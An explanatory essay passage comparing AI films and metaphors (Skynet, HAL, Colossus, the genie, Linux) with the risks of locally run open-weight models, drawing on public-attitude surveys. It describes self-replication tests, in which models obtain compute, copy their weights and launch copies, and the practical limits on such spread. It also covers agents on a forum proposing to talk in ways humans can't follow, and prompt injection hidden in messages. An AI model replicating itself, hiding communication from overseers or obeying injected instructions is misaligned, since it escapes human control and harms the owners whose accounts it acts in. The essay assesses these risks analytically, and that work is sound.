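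*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) also has one computer in a known place, but nobody can switch it off. The United States builds Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains to control its nuclear weapons, gives it its own reactor, and surrounds it with a radioactive moat. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart, and both computers fire missiles when the two governments cut the connection. The designers then try to overload Colossus and secretly disarm the missiles. Both plans fail, and Colossus takes control of the world.

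Both stories suggest that people stay in control as long as they can reach the machine. This is roughly true of a hosted model, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed, but unplugging a gaming PC stops only one copy of a local model.

Misuse of a local model also differs from these films in who wants to keep the machine running. HAL's crew want to disconnect it, and HAL resists. A local model normally doesn't resist being shut down, and its owner can close the program at any time, but an owner who is using it to write phishing messages wants to keep it running.

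### Software on ordinary computers

In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the American military activates its defence system, Skynet, to stop a virus spreading through the world's computers, but the virus turns out to be Skynet itself. Defense.info's *The Future of War* points out that the heroes' quest is to find Skynet's core and destroy the system. They fly to a mountain bunker where they expect the core to be, but find only an old fallout shelter and command post. Skynet has no core because it is software spread across connected computers everywhere.

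Like Skynet, local models such as Alibaba's Qwen have no central copy that anyone could destroy. But Skynet takes over computers against their owners' will, while people download Qwen because they want to use it. Copies of Qwen also don't communicate with each other unless someone connects them.

Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open-weight models, a flaw in one model can cause related failures in many places. These failures could look coordinated from outside, even though each copy of the model was only responding to its own user.

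### Whether a model could spread by itself

Researchers have tested some of the abilities that a real Skynet would need, including self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself without human help. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into smaller tasks. A model has to obtain money and computing power, copy its weights from where they are stored, start the copy on another machine and keep it running. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% within two years.

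AISI ran these tests in controlled settings, so the result does not mean that 60% of real attempts would succeed. A real attempt also requires several steps in a row. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). In the first RepliBench results, models could rent servers but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

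In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could create a working copy of themselves, including some with only 14 billion weights, which is small enough for a home computer. The systems had tools for running commands on a computer that already held their weights, so the experiment showed that some small models can install and start software, but not that they can break into someone else's machine.

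Memory is another obstacle outside the laboratory, because few ordinary computers can hold a large model. GLM-5.3 takes up about 377 GB at 4 bits per weight. If it took over PCs with 8 GB of free memory each, it would have to spread its weights across at least 48 of them, and each token would have to pass through all 48 in turn. If each transfer took 50 milliseconds, the delay would be 2.4 seconds per token, or 20 minutes for a 500-token answer. The chain would also stop whenever someone turned off one of the PCs, unless other machines held copies of the same weights.

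A small model would fit on more machines, but the small models available so far are much worse at hacking into them. A large model could instead run on servers it rents or breaks into, but there are fewer servers than home computers, and professionals usually manage them.

Publishing a model's weights removes one obstacle to self-replication, because the model could download them instead of first having to steal them from its developer.

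Tse and colleagues nevertheless leave loss of control out of the risks their framework identifies for open-weight models, though they adopt limits on it from a companion framework for AI models in general. They see no "substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes this risk worse than keeping a model closed, and they plan to add the risk if such evidence appears. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is consistent with their view, because it involved agents that OpenAI itself was testing. But the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring when models are improving quickly at the relevant tasks.

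### The personal companion

In *Her* (2013), a lonely man called Theodore buys an AI operating system, which names itself Samantha, and falls in love with it. He later learns that Samantha, which had seemed to belong to him alone, is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with hundreds of them. In the end, all the operating systems leave, and Theodore can't stop Samantha from going.

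Although Theodore buys Samantha for his own use, the system behaves more like a hosted model than a local one. It serves many people at once, an upgrade changes how it works, and its users can't keep it. A local companion would talk only to people with access to the computer it runs on. Its owner could change its personality by fine-tuning it, and it would stay for as long as the owner kept the file. That permanence may be a good reason for someone attached to a chatbot to run one at home.

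*Her* encourages viewers to think about what an AI companion might do to its user. The victims of fake nudes and fraud are other people, who never chose to use the model and may not know it exists. Privacy is harmless or even valuable in Theodore's situation, but it also protects a user who makes sexual images of a classmate.

### Robots and glowing brains

A model file has no appearance, so news editors often illustrate AI with a humanoid robot or a glowing blue brain. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal note in *Scary Robots* that tabloids frequently illustrate even innocuous AI stories with the T-800, the killer robot from the *Terminator* films.

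Pictures of robots suggest that AI is dangerous because of what it can do physically. Cave and colleagues worry that this may lead people to think about armed robots instead of existing problems such as biased algorithms. With local models, people might similarly overlook fake images, fraud and hacking, none of which requires a body. Pictures of robots and brains also usually leave out the person using the AI. A more accurate picture of a local model would show someone typing at an ordinary computer, but readers couldn't tell from it that the person was using AI.

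*Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports that, in a Royal Society survey, British people were more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of systems for predictive policing or diagnosing disease. This seems to support the concern about robots, but it doesn't prove that pictures of robots influenced the respondents. A faulty car can kill someone, which is a good reason to fear it whatever pictures people have seen.

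Cave and Dihal argued in 2020 that artists and film-makers usually portray intelligent machines as white, in both colour and ethnicity. The philosopher Alberto Romele argued in 2022 that stock pictures of AI discourage public debate. Both works give reasons to choose different pictures, but neither measured whether the pictures changed viewers' opinions.

Words can also make a model seem human. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) cites an article by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that identifies eight ways in which people describe AI in human terms and explains how to avoid them. A sentence such as "the model wanted to escape" attributes a motive to software, even when no picture of a robot appears with it.

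### What people believe about AI

Cave and Dihal studied about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and grouped the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. For example, the hope that AI will be a perfect friend goes with the fear that people will come to prefer AI to each other. Cave and colleagues then surveyed 1,078 people online, weighting the sample to represent the UK population, to find out how widespread these ideas were. Participants rated each idea from concerning to exciting and from unlikely to likely. The table shows the ideas closest to the films and pictures above, with the hope of an easier life for comparison.

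| Idea in the survey | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| AI provides smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |

None of the eight ideas in the survey involved a private person using AI to harm someone else. The weapons question was about the military, and the others were about effects on users, jobs or humanity as a whole. The results are therefore useful for understanding fears of powerful computers, but they provide very little evidence about fears of local misuse.

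The survey also asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible description of computers doing things such as learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. When asked about their own influence, 61.8% disagreed that they could affect how AI develops. They thought that companies, scientists or governments were in charge, or that nobody could stop the technology, which one person felt was already "out of the bottle".

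People who download a model have more control over their own copy than these answers suggest. But the respondents were right about the earlier stage of training and release, because home users have little influence over which models Alibaba or Google trains and publishes.

Only 14 participants mentioned fiction. The works they named were all films or television series, including *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* six times and *The Terminator* twice. Cave and colleagues consider this number too small to draw conclusions from. It also doesn't rule out that fiction influenced participants, because people can pick up an idea from a film and forget where it came from.

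Pictures of AI don't easily explain some differences between groups. People with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than humans (38.7%, compared with 47.1% of the others). This surprised the researchers, given how often tabloids use pictures of the T-800. Men were more likely than women to have heard of the idea (48.0%, compared with 39.3%), perhaps because writers long aimed science fiction at adolescent boys. The men might also have read more about technology, and the survey could not distinguish between the two explanations.

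Later research has not found that familiarity makes people less worried. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a third of the public reported using chatbots at least monthly, and more people than before said they understood AI. But a growing share expected it to do more harm than good to society, and people still often described it with the words "scary" and "worry". Experience may have given people better reasons to worry, or news about AI may have become more alarming.

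Metaphors can reveal ideas that people find hard to explain in an ordinary survey. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), researchers collected over 12,000 answers from Americans over 12 months and grouped them into 20 common metaphors. People's choice of metaphor was related to how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. This is a correlation, so thinking of AI as a thief might make people distrust it, or people who already distrust it might choose that metaphor.

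None of these surveys was designed to measure opinions about models on home computers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) criticises research for typically treating AI as a single thing instead of asking about particular uses. Someone might want strict controls on an AI system that assesses benefit claims and none on a program that summarises their own notes. A general question about "AI" would combine these opinions into one answer.

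### Whether films and words change opinions

To test whether a film changes opinions, researchers have to randomly assign people to watch either that film or something else. If people choose their own films, those who already worry about AI may choose more films about dangerous machines.

In a survey experiment published in 2018 by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, Americans who had seen more films about frightening, armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This correlation was stronger among participants whom the researchers had reminded of popular films before asking for their opinions. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that films affect the opinions of people who already know them well. It can't establish that watching those films caused the original difference, or how long a reminder's effect lasts.

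The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, describes a 2011 study in which participants read a short text that called crime either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about a virus put more emphasis on policies resembling public health measures. But most people in both groups still chose law enforcement, and attempts to repeat this kind of result have had mixed success.

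The term used for a computer system can also affect people's opinions of it. In two experiments with 397 and 622 participants, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described decision-making systems using terms such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "computer program". The term affected how complex participants thought the systems were and how they evaluated them. A similar experiment could test whether calling the same model "open-source AI", "downloadable AI" or "uncontrolled AI" changes support for restrictions, though not whether the restrictions would work.

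### Nuclear weapons, the genie and Linux

Politicians and company executives also use comparisons to explain unfamiliar technology. President Johnson's advisers used them in 1965 when they argued over which earlier conflict Vietnam most resembled, according to an essay from the Rockefeller Foundation. In his review, Maas collects 55 comparisons for AI and examines what each encourages policymakers to notice. He doesn't consider any of them simply right or wrong, because a comparison can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another.

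Three comparisons are especially relevant to open-weight models:

| Comparison | Where it fits | What it hides | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Training the largest models requires scarce equipment | People can copy a finished model at almost no cost | Licences, inspections and treaties |
| A genie out of the bottle | Nobody can recall published weights | Each new release is a separate decision | Giving up on control, or preventing the first release |
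| Linux | Anyone can use and adapt the model | People can't read weights as they read code | Publishing openly and fixing flaws together |

The nuclear comparison draws attention to competition between states and the spread of dangerous technology. It works best for training, because large purchases of advanced chips, like those of enriched uranium, are hard to hide. It works less well for trained models, because inspectors can weigh a country's uranium to check whether it has given any away, but copying a model file leaves the original intact.

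Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can also lead to rules that protect established technology companies from competition without preventing other people from building powerful AI, according to an objection quoted in Making Science Public (2024). The objection is more convincing for small models than for those that need thousands of chips. Calling for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, also implies that the agency would have something to count and inspect, which would be much easier with data centres than with gaming PCs.

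The genie comparison accurately describes weights that a developer has already published. It doesn't apply to later models, because developers still choose which ones to publish, as Alibaba does with Qwen. People often overlook this when they say that "AI" is out of the bottle. The saying is also more fatalistic than the story in the *Arabian Nights*, in which the fisherman tricks the genie into returning to its container.

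Maas lists related comparisons with gods and demons, which suggest a force beyond human understanding or control. These comparisons make more sense for a future AI system that acts independently than for a model on a gaming graphics card. Calling such a model supernatural makes it harder to see that a company's staff decide to publish the model's weights and a user decides what to ask it.

Supporters of open weights often compare them to Linux, a free operating system whose code anyone can read and improve. The July 2026 letter published by Microsoft bases this argument on the history of open-source software in general. Open-weight models have some of the same advantages. However, a programmer can find the faulty line in Linux, correct it and explain the correction, while no single one of a model's billions of weights contains its ability to write a phishing message.

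Openness also doesn't guarantee that someone will find a flaw quickly. The Heartbleed flaw remained in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption program, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Companies could then fix their own servers by installing an update. Maas warns against assuming that AI works the same way. In computer security, publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders, but AI can exploit weaknesses in society that are much harder to repair, such as people's trust in a familiar voice on the phone.

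Comparisons can also affect court decisions. In lawsuits over image models such as Stable Diffusion, artists called the models "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. Critics replied that a model is more like an inspector who measures artworks without keeping copies. If a court accepted the collage comparison, it might treat distributing the weights as distributing the pictures. That would affect people who download a model as well as the company that trained it.

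The analogy in Maas's review that best fits misuse on home computers is AI as a tool for malicious people. It draws attention to what criminals can do with a model and how many more attacks they can carry out. It is less helpful for understanding accidents or the benefits of private use, but unlike HAL or the genie, it puts a person in control of the machine.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In early 2026, OpenClaw and Moltbook brought several of these images together. OpenClaw, by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, is an open-source program that lets a language model read files, use a browser and answer messages for its owner. It runs on the owner's computer, and some people bought small Apple desktops just to run it. Moltbook, which opened at the end of January, was an online forum where such agents could post while people watched.

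Agents on Moltbook discussed consciousness, invented a religion and suggested talking in ways that humans couldn't follow. Elon Musk called this the very early stages of the singularity, the point at which AI would improve beyond human control, but *MIT Technology Review* called the site "peak AI theater". More than a million agents on private computers could easily look like the beginning of Skynet to a reader who knew *Terminator 3*.

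Moltbook claimed about 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person. The site also had no reliable way to check whether an agent or a person had written a post. An agent might write about escaping human control because its owner had told it to, or because its training data included many stories about AI doing so.

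Most of the agents depended on a few companies, although they looked decentralised. OpenClaw itself ran on users' own computers, but most users connected it to hosted models such as Claude or GPT, which ran on company servers. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore see the requests and close the accounts, and Moltbook's operator could take the forum offline.

The more ordinary danger came from what owners allowed their agents to do. An agent that could read email and run commands might follow harmful instructions hidden in a message or forum post. Wiz also found that Moltbook had left its database open, exposing access keys that anyone could have used to post in the names of its registered agents. The site's operator could fix the database for everyone, but each owner had to decide which files and accounts an agent could use.

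OpenClaw can also work with a local model if the computer has enough memory, and then no AI company can cut off its access to the model. Closing Moltbook would stop such an agent from posting there, but the agent would still have access to its owner's files and email until the owner switched it off.
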